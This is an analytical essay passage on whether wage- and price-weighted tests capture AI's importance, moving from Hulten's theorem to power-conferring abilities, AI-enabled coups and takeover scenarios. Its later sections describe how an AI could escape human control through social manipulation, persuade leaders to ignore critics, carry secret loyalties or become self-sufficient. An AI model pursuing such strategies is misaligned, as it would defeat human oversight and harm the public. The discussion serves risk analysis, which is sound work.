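Test designers use wages and fees as weights partly because those figures are easy to find. A better reason is that, under certain conditions, the amount people spend on a kind of work measures how much the whole economy would gain if somebody did that work slightly better. The economist Charles Hulten published this result, now called Hulten's theorem, in 1978.

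### The case for trusting prices

An industry becomes more productive when it makes more from the same workers, machines and materials. If its productivity rises by a small percentage *g*, then by Hulten's theorem the country's total output rises by about

(industry's sales ÷ GDP) × g

Suppose a country has a GDP of $1 trillion and its haulage firms have sales of $20 billion, which is 2 per cent of GDP. A 5 per cent gain in haulage productivity raises output by 0.1 per cent, or $1 billion. The extra haulage would also sell for $1 billion at current prices.

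The theorem holds for an economy in which competing firms take prices as given, supply meets demand in every market, and the amount of labour and other basic resources is fixed. Each good's price then equals what one more unit is worth to its buyers, and workers and materials are already where they are worth most, so rearranging them after a small improvement adds almost nothing. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, explain that an economist who knows an industry's sales therefore doesn't need to know who supplies whom, or how easily buyers could switch to something else, to estimate the improvement's effect.

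The theorem supports weighting a firm by its sales as a share of GDP, but not by its value added. Suppose the bakery described earlier, with sales of $100 and value added of $60, buys its $40 of inputs from a mill that buys nothing itself, and these two firms are the whole economy. The bakery's sales then equal GDP, so baking 1 per cent more bread from the same flour and labour raises the economy's output by 1 per cent. Weighting the bakery by value added would give only 0.6 per cent.

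The case for using wage bills is stronger. If only the workers in an industry become more productive, the correct weight for their improvement is their wage bill divided by GDP. In the invented economy of five occupations, GDP is $8.5 million, and the developers, lawyers and accountants together earn $3.5 million. Software that made all three groups 1 per cent more productive would add about $35,000, or 0.41 per cent, to GDP. The best argument for weighting tasks by pay is that a task's weight is then proportional to the value of a small improvement in the labour that performs it.

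Economists use the theorem to forecast the effects of AI. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) estimates the gain in GDP by multiplying the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. If AI affected 5 per cent of tasks, weighted by cost, and saved 15 per cent on each, GDP would rise by 0.75 per cent. Using his own inputs, he expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of those inputs and got 0.7 points. They disagree with Acemoglu about what AI can do, but both sides accept that a task's current cost shows how much it matters.

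### Walmart and the power stations

Hulten's theorem is an approximation that works for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi show how badly it can fail for large ones by comparing Walmart with electricity production. Each has sales of roughly 4 per cent of US GDP, so the theorem implies that the same loss of productivity in either would do equal damage. But a large loss of electricity would do more damage, because factories can't run without it, whereas Walmart's customers can go to other shops.

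Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means that the inputs must be used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At an elasticity of one, an input's share of spending stays the same however scarce it becomes, because its price rises just enough to offset the fall in quantity. Below one, the price rises faster than the quantity falls. Studies that Baqaee and Farhi cite find elasticities well below one between the materials that industries buy, and sometimes close to zero in the short run.

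We can use their model to work out what happens to an economy with two inputs, one of which accounts for 2 per cent of spending. Let *x* be the supply of the small input relative to normal, *e* the elasticity, and *Y* total output relative to normal. Then

Y = (0.02 × x^((e−1)/e) + 0.98)^(e/(e−1))

With an elasticity of 0.5, this simplifies to *Y* = 1/(0.02/*x* + 0.98). If the supply of the small input halves, *Y* falls to 1/1.02, a loss of 2.0 per cent. Multiplying the input's 2 per cent share by the 50 per cent cut in its supply would have predicted a loss of 1 per cent. The error grows quickly as substitution gets harder.

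| Elasticity | Output lost if the input halves | Output gained if the input doubles | Input's share of spending after it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 6.3% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 23.6% | 0.2% | 91% |

In the last row, halving an input that accounts for 2 per cent of spending cuts the economy's output by nearly a quarter. Doubling the same input adds almost nothing, because there is too little of everything else to use it with. A price therefore measures what a little more or less of something is worth at present, but gives very little indication of what would happen if most of it disappeared.

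These losses also depend on how quickly people can respond. The table assumes that nobody can move to the damaged industry in time. If the shortage arose because the industry's productivity had halved, and workers could move there freely, the loss in the last row would shrink from 23.6 to about 1.9 per cent. Baqaee and Farhi consider it more realistic to assume that workers cannot move in the short run. A country facing a war or coup rarely has ten years to replace lost power stations, and it will suffer far more if it has only ten days.

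The oil crises of the 1970s are a real example. Cuts by oil-exporting countries, followed by revolution and war in Iran, raised the price of a barrel from $3.50 in 1972 to $37 in 1980. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that oil production fell 13 per cent below its trend. Crude oil accounted for 1.8 per cent of world GDP in 1972, and multiplying the fall in production by that share gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output. By 1979 oil's share had reached 7.6 per cent. Using the average of the two shares, 4.7 per cent, raises the estimated loss to 0.61 per cent.

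The original weight therefore understated the damage by a factor of 2.6. That error is large but much smaller than those at the bottom of the table, and other forces may have added to the harm. Marginal Revolution's *In Understanding Business Fluctuations Not all GDP is Equal* (2017) notes that rapid rises in oil prices preceded almost all US recessions and seem to matter much more than the oil industry's size would suggest.

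Substitution can also make prices misleading in the other direction. Firms within an industry often sell similar things, so a firm that improves a lot takes customers from the others, and the economy gains more than the firm's original share would suggest. Cheap AI workers might have the same effect in occupations where they can fully replace people. A price can overstate or understate a task's importance, depending on whether the change is a gain or a loss and on what can replace the task.

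### Farm machines and top hats

Oil's share of world spending more than quadrupled in seven years because oil became scarce. Automation usually lowers the share of spending that goes to the work it takes over, as it did with farming. More than half of English workers once worked on the land, but only about 1 per cent do now. Farm machines can outperform people at most of what the English workforce used to do, yet nobody would say that they perform half of today's economically valuable work.

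Some people have proposed measuring AI's share of valuable work after workers have found other jobs and prices have changed. AI would meet the definition if its share were still more than half. Most income would then go to the owners of AI systems, and labour would receive well under half of GDP. This version excludes the tractor, as well as fifty years of ordinary software that gradually took over half of the tasks people perform now, which few would call the arrival of AGI.

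But something that changed the world can make up a tiny share of the economy once the economy has adjusted to it. If somebody in 1800 could ask us how much of our economy is farm machinery, we would give a very small number. We would also give a very small number for top hats, and they might conclude that neither invention would matter much.

In an invented village of 100 workers, 60 grow food and 40 do everything else. All earn the same, so farming has 60 per cent of the wage bill. The village then gets machines that grow the same food for almost nothing. The 60 farmers take up other work, and the village produces two and a half times as much of everything except food. Farming's share of the wage bill falls to zero, which shows only that growing food no longer requires paid labour. The old share of 60 per cent is a fair guide to how much the machines changed. The village still depends on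 farming, and would run short of food if the machines broke down.

AI could produce the same confusion. If AI systems could do any desk job very cheaply, competition might drive the price of desk work close to zero, and most income might go to skilled manual workers. AI would then look minor if measured by its share of income after the economy adjusted, even though it could do nearly all mental work. Weights fixed at one year's prices avoid this problem because they reflect what the work was worth while people were doing it, but they don't show which tasks will be scarce later.

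### Tasks that hold back the rest

Computers show how a falling price can hide growing use. A chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones as saying that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

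Jones and Tonetti explain this with "weak links", tasks that hold back total output because nothing else can replace them. They assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, based on other researchers' low estimates for capital and labour. At that value, every task is essential, and total output stays finite even with an infinite supply of some tasks. For example, even if engineers make computing almost free, somebody still has to decide what to compute and act on the answer.

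The same value gives a rough idea of how much the economy would grow if AI could do "most economically valuable work". Suppose AI did exactly half of all work, by value, in unlimited amounts and at no cost. If none of the displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, total output would rise by only about 35 per cent. If they all moved and did those tasks as well as the people already doing them, output would grow to about 2.7 times its former size. Either increase would be very large by historical standards, but output would still be limited by the half of the work that AI could not do.

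Jones and Tonetti also find that automation has a much larger effect eventually than it does at first. A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine becomes slightly cheaper, so the switch initially saves almost nothing. The gain comes later because machines improve faster than people, by an estimated 3 percentage points or more a year. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth up to 2023. Someone looking at prices at the time of each switch would have seen little sign of this. The 87 per cent figure is uncertain, however, because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

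Forecasts differ on how long weak links will restrain growth. If AI continues historical patterns, annual growth in their model reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy starts to automate as fast as the computer industry has, no weak links remain by around 2060 and incomes grow without limit. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but expects automation to come sooner and growth to reach at least 30 per cent by then. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), give about even odds that widespread automation will occur and be followed by growth of that order by the end of the century. They argue that many objections about bottlenecks do not specify how much growth a bottleneck would still permit. The disagreement is mainly about when AI will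 be able to do the last essential tasks, and nobody can identify those tasks from market weights.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because a rubber seal failed, and the seal's price did not reflect that the crew's lives depended on it. Weak links like this matter even more when someone wants to cause harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks, since damaging one link can cause great harm. His examples are AI systems that help people hack the financial system or misuse a virology laboratory. An attacker needs to be good at only a few tasks, and wages are a poor guide to which tasks those are.

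### Work without a market price

Hulten's theorem and Baqaee and Farhi's correction to it start from sales. Armies, courts and legislatures sell almost nothing, and GDP values most of their work at what it costs to provide. If an army became twice as good at deterring attack on the same budget, measured GDP would stay the same. If a government paid its soldiers more, the army's share of GDP would rise even if the soldiers were no better at fighting.

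Researchers often avoid the problem by leaving government out. Baqaee and Farhi drop the government sectors from the American data behind their simulations, and Jones and Tonetti's main estimates cover private business. That's reasonable in studies of productivity, because nobody can calculate a service's productivity from its cost alone. But it means the economists who have done most to correct market weights have no corrected weight for defence.

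Prices also leave out benefits and harms to people outside the sale. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2 per cent of the total gains from their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers through lower prices. At that rate, an innovation that earns its maker $2 million is worth about $100 million to society. Harms can also be left out. A programmer who writes software for criminals may earn an ordinary programmer's fee, which doesn't include the losses of the hospitals that the software shuts down.

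Some acts with large consequences are not bought or sold. A general earns the same salary whether he decides to attack on Tuesday or Thursday. An officer ordered to arrest the parliament can obey or refuse without changing that day's national accounts. Dividing the officer's salary by the hours spent deciding would give a figure unrelated to the consequences of the decision.

Seizing office raises a further difficulty because it can change who controls a country's output without changing the amount. Market weights are designed to measure contributions to total output, so they would give a successful coup a weight near zero even if every price were accurate, the economy were more competitive and the statistics were more complete.

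### A small payroll for AI research

The effects of AI research may be far larger than its payroll. Even if 10,000 people led the field and earned $1 million each, their combined pay would be $10 billion, or about 0.03 per cent of US GDP. If tasks are weighted by wages, a system that could do all of their work and nothing else would score close to zero. Yet that system might speed up the development of every later AI system, including those that could do everyone else's work.

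METR spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

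The size of the acceleration is uncertain. The new pace was 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. Outsiders also cannot fully check the reasoning. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The tests mainly involve tasks with clear answers, so the gain on messier work could be smaller.

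Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the pace of AI progress has doubled, researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are arriving faster, they must arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and have an elasticity of substitution of one, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate requires nine times as much labour. After allowing for the easiest discoveries running out sooner, Cotra estimates a speed-up of roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report.

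That calculation depends heavily on the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.7, tripling the rate of discovery would take about 26 times as much labour, and without more experiments, no amount of labour could raise the rate more than about fivefold. So either researchers have gained even more from AI than Cotra thinks, or labour and experiments replace each other fairly easily in this field, or the overall pace has not quite doubled.

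Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI had earlier argued that most of AI's value will come from outside research. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* cites official estimates that private research and development added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Including public research raises the figure to about 0.4 points, a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. Erdil and Barnett conclude that the way to create the most value is to "automate whatever is being paid the most money in the current economy".

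This is close to Hulten's reasoning, and it is a good argument about total economic value. But Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that companies capture little of the benefit from their own research, which is a reason not to judge research by what companies spend on it. They agree that fully automating research would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, even if nobody used the technology for anything else.

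They argue less convincingly that AI will replace much of the general workforce before it replaces researchers, because research requires such a wide range of abilities. Of 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists, they judge that only six require abstract reasoning alone. But medical scientists handle tissue samples and toxic chemicals, while AI researchers do most of their work on computers. AI can also make researchers much faster without replacing them entirely. METR found a large acceleration at Anthropic at a time when no AI agent could complete even half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

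Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI can keep accelerating its own development, because experiments need computing power and chips take time to make. They pointed out that earlier tools had automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. METR's findings make that observation out of date, at least at one company. Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Limits on computing power could still slow progress after that.

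Both sides could be right, because they ask different questions. Most AI revenue may come from ordinary work, as Erdil and Barnett expect, while a few thousand researchers determine how quickly AI improves and who has the best systems. A company that progresses twice as fast as its rivals gains a year's lead every year, whatever share of GDP its researchers earn. A market-weighted test would show that advantage only when the company's systems began to do more of other people's work.

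### States do pay for power

Defenders of market weights can fairly reply that governments know power is valuable and spend heavily on it. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, military spending came to about 2.5 per cent of world GDP in 2024 and 3.4 per cent of American GDP. Yet soldiers get zero weight in tests built from O\*NET. Anyone who took "economically valuable" seriously would include defence at roughly its real cost, which would solve part of the problem.

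The reply works best for small changes, as Hulten's theorem does. A sensible government increases its defence budget until another dollar for the army does about as much good as another dollar for schools or hospitals. We can then infer from the budget what the last dollar is worth, but not what the country would lose without an army, just as we can't tell from a household's water bill what it would pay to avoid dying of thirst.

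Defence budgets also combine tasks of very different importance. They cover canteens, pensions and paint as well as campaign planning, and the planners' salaries are a small part of the total. A test could therefore give defence as a whole the right weight but assign most of that weight to tasks with little influence on who wins. No budget has a line for seizing office, though governments do pay for guards, courts and intelligence services that make it harder.

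Defence's share of an economy can also change faster than anyone could rebuild a test. Ukraine spent roughly 3 per cent of its GDP on its armed forces in 2021, the year before Russia's full-scale invasion, and 34 per cent in 2024. A test weighted by its 2021 spending would have given military work less than a tenth of the weight that a test based on 2024 spending would give it, when the country's survival depended on that work.

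## Which tasks are said to confer power, and would excelling at them be enough?

A budget or a wage bill cannot show which tasks decide who holds power, so several writers have tried to list those tasks directly. The best-known list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) asks how a machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", his term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. He describes six abilities as "superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, gives the use of each:

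- intelligence amplification, for making itself more intelligent;
- strategizing, for reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition;
- social manipulation, for winning support and escaping human control;
- hacking, for stealing money, hardware and infrastructure;
- technology research, for creating weapons, surveillance and space transport;
- economic productivity, for making money to spend on taking over the world.

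The Charter defines AGI entirely by economic work, whereas Bostrom includes economic productivity as one of six abilities, and treats it mainly as a way to pay for things.

He also counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. GDPval compares a system with one professional at a time. A system could therefore beat every programmer in the test and still be far from a hacking superpower, because the world has millions of programmers and they have AI systems too.

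A machine would not need all six abilities at the start. For example, one that was very good at AI research might use that ability to give itself social skills.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned Bostrom's assumption that much greater intelligence brings much greater power. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominance to a fairly small improvement on the brains of other animals. Davis replied that a much larger improvement before humans appeared had produced no such dominance. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule over them. This is a good objection to treating intelligence in general as power, but it is weaker against the list, because Bostrom defines abilities such as hacking by what they achieve.

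### Later lists

*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, a 2025 post by benwr on the forum LessWrong, argues that people worried about AI should watch for "strategically superhuman" agents, which would be better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. They would need to predict how individuals and groups will behave, persuade people and build coalitions, and plan and gather resources over years. Benwr associates these skills with the best chief executives, military officers and statesmen.

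An agent like this need not be good at everything. As benwr points out, it doesn't matter whether the agent can solve a Rubik's Cube with its own hands, because it could pay or persuade a person to do it. A test that included every kind of manual work would lower the agent's score for lacking skills it could easily hire people to provide.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought consider how a small group could use AI to seize control of a state. They are concerned about abilities such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence.

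Hendrycks and colleagues, whose definition of AGI uses a well-educated adult as its standard, also define several strategically relevant types of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Pandemic AI could engineer and produce new pathogens. Cyberwarfare AI could carry out multi-stage attacks on power grids, financial systems and defence networks. Self-Sustaining AI could run indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence, while Recursive AI could carry out all of AI research without people. The list also includes superintelligence and Replacement AI, which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than humans. Replacement AI is the closest to OpenAI's definition but much more demanding, because OpenAI requires only "most" economically valuable work. An AI could be capable of starting a pandemic while falling far short of both of these standards.

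AI companies also list dangerous abilities in their safety frameworks, which set out what each company tests for and how it will respond. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives the criteria for tracking an ability, which do not include economic value. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and the harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy.

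Persuasion is the most disputed item. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk in that version. But Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still included harmful manipulation in April 2026. So does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published a month later to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) nevertheless calls its safety framework, which omits manipulation, the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

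The table shows which abilities each list includes. OpenAI's column refers to the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Ability | Bostrom | benwr | Forethought | Hendrycks and colleagues | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Does it have a market price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | Yes, for security work |
| Weapons, including pathogens | yes | – | yes | yes | yes | yes | Governments pay for some; others are illegal |
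| AI research | yes | – | – | yes | yes | yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | yes | yes | yes | – | – | yes | Yes, in advertising and lobbying |
| Long-term strategy | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – | Partly, in the pay of executives and officers |
| Gaining money or resources | yes | yes | – | yes | – | – | Yes |

Hacking and weapons are each on five of the six lists. Strategy is on only three, and neither company's framework includes it. The companies list abilities that could cause severe harm and that they can test for. It is much easier to test whether a model can break into a server than whether it could hold a coalition together for five years, so strategy's absence from their frameworks doesn't show that it matters less.

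Most of these abilities are for sale in some form, but wage statistics record only what employers pay for the legal uses. A security tester and a criminal may break into a network in the same way, but only the tester's salary appears in the official figures. For the ability to cause a pandemic, the nearest paid occupation is probably virologist, and a virologist's salary reflects the value of research and vaccines. OpenAI's framework also notes that biological capabilities can lead to cures as well as weapons. A market-weighted test would give such an ability some weight, but that weight would reflect the value of the cures.

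### Power before growth

If these abilities differ from the ones that raise economic output, AI might change who holds power before it noticeably changes the economy. Kokotajlo (2020) argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that this is likely. He compares the date of a "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, with the date when world GDP growth noticeably accelerates, for example to 9 per cent a year or more.

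Both events would follow from advances in AI, but they may require different abilities and take different lengths of time. Suppose AI gains the abilities needed to accelerate the economy in year *A*, and growth rises *L* years later. It gains the abilities needed to seize control in year *B*, and somebody uses them successfully *M* years later. Power changes hands first if

B + M < A + L

Suppose, for illustration, that the economic abilities arrive in 2030 and take six years to affect growth, while the political ones arrive in 2032 and take one year to use. Control is then lost in 2033, before growth accelerates in 2036, even though the economic abilities came first.

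Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect *L* to be longer than *M*. Accelerating the world economy means designing products, building factories and competing with established companies, often under regulations that slow this work, whereas Hernán Cortés took about two years to conquer Mexico. AI that replaces millions of workers has to be cheaper than they are, but a political faction might pay $1 million a day for one brilliant AI adviser. In a cold war, governments might also keep their best systems secret, so the technology would affect the balance of power without being on sale.

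A takeover might not require an army. Kokotajlo suggests that a hostile AI system could win by persuading powerful people to keep ignoring the small group who are worried about it. That would be much easier than transforming the world economy.

His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world growth did not pick up much until around 1850. He thinks that by 1700 it was fairly clear which part of the world would dominate, and that other societies could have done little to change this.

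*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter objected that European growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14 per cent a year, which doubles a population in 500 years. At that rate, a population would have grown about 4,000-fold from 5000 BC to AD 1000, whereas common estimates for the world are nearer 50-fold. Kokotajlo replied that he had meant the point of no return came before 1700, but he accepted that the case supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world GDP.

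The objection is a good one. People who watched only the world total would have missed a change visible in the conquering countries. Colonialism is also an imperfect example of superior skill, since smallpox and a great many local allies helped Cortés.

Other replies concerned the lag before growth. Matthew Barnett supported Kokotajlo by citing research on technologies such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo, which can reduce output at first because businesses have to reorganise around them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was unconvinced. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano expects growth to accelerate first because companies can develop AI products much faster than earlier products, and so will deploy each generation before a substantially better one arrives.

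Kokotajlo's general point still holds despite these replies, because the two dates may not be close together. But his argument is about GDP, and a test such as GDPval can measure an economic ability in year *A*, without the delay *L*. In the invented example, that would give three years' warning before control is lost. If the political abilities came first, the test would give no warning.

### Listening for submarines

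A small scientific field can matter a great deal to the balance of power. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with national security leaders, gives the example of undersea sensing. Three NATO countries and Russia rely on submarines that carry nuclear missiles and are very hard to find. An enemy that destroyed every missile base on land would still face retaliation from the sea, which is a strong reason not to attack. If an enemy could locate all the submarines, that reason would disappear.

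Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Ten years of work would then produce a century of progress, so the sensors of 2040 would be those otherwise expected in 2130. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. In this scenario, before the last one enters service, the science of detecting it would already be fifty years ahead of the level planners would have expected by the end of its working life.

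AI could plausibly help navies detect submarines. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and researchers already use AI to separate such faint signals from noise and to combine readings from different sensors. Magnetic detectors made with superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, are extremely sensitive but must be kept very cold. If AI helped find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, navies could deploy these detectors more easily. Pruet and colleagues say that AI has shown promise in this search but that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

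Like AI research, the field would have almost no weight in a test based on wages. If, hypothetically, 2,000 specialists in the United States earned $150,000 each, their wages would total $300 million, or about 0.001 per cent of GDP. Even a test designer with a larger budget might not think to include them, because labour statistics don't show the fact about nuclear strategy that makes them important.

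The tenfold acceleration is an assumption, however, and experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science. Pruet and colleagues quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who warn that AI could even slow science down if it makes good predictions from wrong theories and so keeps those theories in use. Better sensors would also have to be manufactured and deployed across an ocean, which requires ships and takes years, and the other side could use AI to make its submarines quieter. The example shows how much could depend on a tiny field, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely the danger is.

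Technologies with an ordinary commercial purpose can have similar effects. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough to determine a ship's longitude, was meant for commercial navigation. It also helped European navies reach countries that had previously been safe from them, which nobody would have predicted from spending on clocks.

### An agent on a laptop

An agent that excels at strategy may still lack the resources to carry out its plans. A commenter under benwr's post imagined running a small agent on a laptop with little money, no compatible goals and no enforced limits. By benwr's criteria, humanity might seem to have lost as soon as the agent started running, yet the agent would achieve very little.

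In reply, benwr said that "strategically superhuman" describes what an agent can do in its actual situation. An agent on a laptop qualifies only if it has the resources to compete with the most capable groups of humans, and an agent sealed inside a simulation has no strategic power, however clever it is. The commenter still doubted that strategy alone would be so dangerous, but agreed that an AI system with $10 billion and better strategy than humans could do a fair amount of damage.

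This answer rescues the definition but makes it much harder to use as a test. An examiner could measure an agent's skill by giving it strategic problems. To find out whether the agent was strategically superhuman in benwr's sense, the examiner would also need to know how much money and computing power it had and who its allies were, all of which could change even if the agent stayed the same.

A skilled agent could presumably acquire resources, which is why benwr includes that ability in the list. An agent that started with $1,000 and doubled its money every month would have more than $10 billion after two years. But the later doublings would be much harder, since large profits attract competitors and banks can freeze accounts. The reading group on Bostrom's book discussed a similar case, in which an AI trades shares so well that it gains a large part of the world's wealth. One participant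 replied that governments would close the stock markets rather than let a single trader dominate them. That may be too confident, but the trader's wealth does depend on other people continuing to honour its claims.

Computing power may become a particularly important resource. Pruet and colleagues ask whether a country with ten times as much of it as its adversary could make scientific discoveries decisively faster, but leave the question open. They suggest measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could redirect its computing in an emergency. Two countries with identical models could differ greatly on both measures.

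### Keeping the lights on

Software also needs machines to run on, and at present it needs people to maintain them. Ajeya Cotra has proposed a milestone that takes this into account, a completely self-sufficient AI population. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes it as a set of AI systems, together with chips, power plants, factories and robots, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

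This requires much more than intelligence. The systems would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out chips, mine very pure quartz and build new factories. Over longer periods they would need to find new materials and protect themselves against dangers such as geomagnetic storms. AI systems might be able to do all this but still not qualify because people had never put them in charge of the power plants. Cotra thinks this dependence on deployment is an advantage of her milestone, because she expects companies to automate chip production quickly once they can. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

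Much of this is paid work, done by people such as electricians, miners and machine operators, although GDPval leaves out their physical tasks. A market-weighted test that included physical work would measure part of what self-sufficiency requires, but it would give no extra weight to the jobs that keep chips running.

An AI system also does not need to be self-sufficient to take power. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world by manipulating or coercing humans while still depending on them for physical work. Human rulers have always depended on other people to grow their food. An AI system that intended to kill everyone would need to become self-sufficient first, because otherwise it would be killing the people it depended on.

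In a later post, Cotra defines three levels of automation of a sector. At "adequacy", machines can produce at least something without people. At "parity", removing the machines would slow the sector down more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, as it does in chess. She thinks supremacy in producing AI, which includes everything from mines to chip factories, would also bring supremacy in almost any physical contest with a measurable result. By then every country's military would be fully automated, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to. At that extreme, economic and military ability would probably go together. The difficult period comes before that, when machines are better than people at some of the necessary work but not all of it.

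### Who obeys whom

Power over people depends on whether they cooperate. A president's order can move an army because soldiers and officials recognise the office. They would ignore the same order from a stranger, even if it were better reasoned. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore pay close attention to loyalty in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Two of the three main dangers they describe are that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them personally, and that somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others rely on. The third is that a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable AI.

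Even a skill test that covered every ability in the table would not detect disloyalty, because a model that obeys the law and one that secretly obeys a general could produce identical strategic plans.

Controlling access to AI can also confer power. *Mythos and AI Enabled Coups* is named after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities. The paper argues that a state is not fully sovereign if it cannot defend its own networks without privileged access to an American company's systems. People planning a coup might try to pressure or infiltrate whichever institution controls the best AI, which would not require them to develop any unusual skill themselves.

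Narayanan and Kapoor make a more general argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to modify one's environment and argue that it matters more than intelligence for predicting AI's effects. Humans today have far more power than our prehistoric ancestors, mostly because of better technology rather than better brains. If power depends on more than intelligence, societies can let AI become more capable while limiting what it is allowed to control. This is a strong argument that intelligence does not automatically become power, but it is less reassuring if companies and governments have an incentive to hand over control, as they will when systems that act without human approval outcompete those that wait for it.

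A simple model illustrates why the same skill can be much more useful to some actors than to others. Suppose the chance of achieving a political aim is skill × resources × access, each measured from 0 to 1. A ministry with mediocre advice might have skill of 0.5, resources of 0.8 and access of 0.9, which gives it a 36 per cent chance. An AI system that raised its skill to 0.9 would increase that chance to about 65 per cent. For an agent on a laptop with resources of 0.01 and access of 0.1, the same improvement would increase the chance from 0.05 to 0.09 per cent. The numbers are invented, and real politics doesn't follow a formula, but skill probably multiplies what its user already has more than it adds a fixed amount.

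That agrees with RAND's *For Geopolitics, What AI Can't Do Will Be as Important* (2025), which describes AI competition as "layered atop, rather than distinct from, existing power structures". Developing AI takes infrastructure, investment and skilled people, which are concentrated in the United States and China. RAND therefore sees little chance that middle-sized powers will use AI to leap ahead, although a country that makes an essential component, as Taiwan does with chips, can still have great influence. RAND also says AI might greatly strengthen some non-state armed groups, which could use it to write malicious code or develop biological weapons. The existing hierarchy is therefore a better guide to who can use AI to govern or conquer than to who can use it to cause damage.

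Institutions also have to be able to use good advice. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mainly on assimilation, and compared an army that cannot adopt it to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Adopting AI badly can be worse than not adopting it at all. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 after a combination of human error and a poorly designed display. RAND warns that AI systems that present information confusingly could likewise give commanders false confidence.

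### Rivals with the same tools

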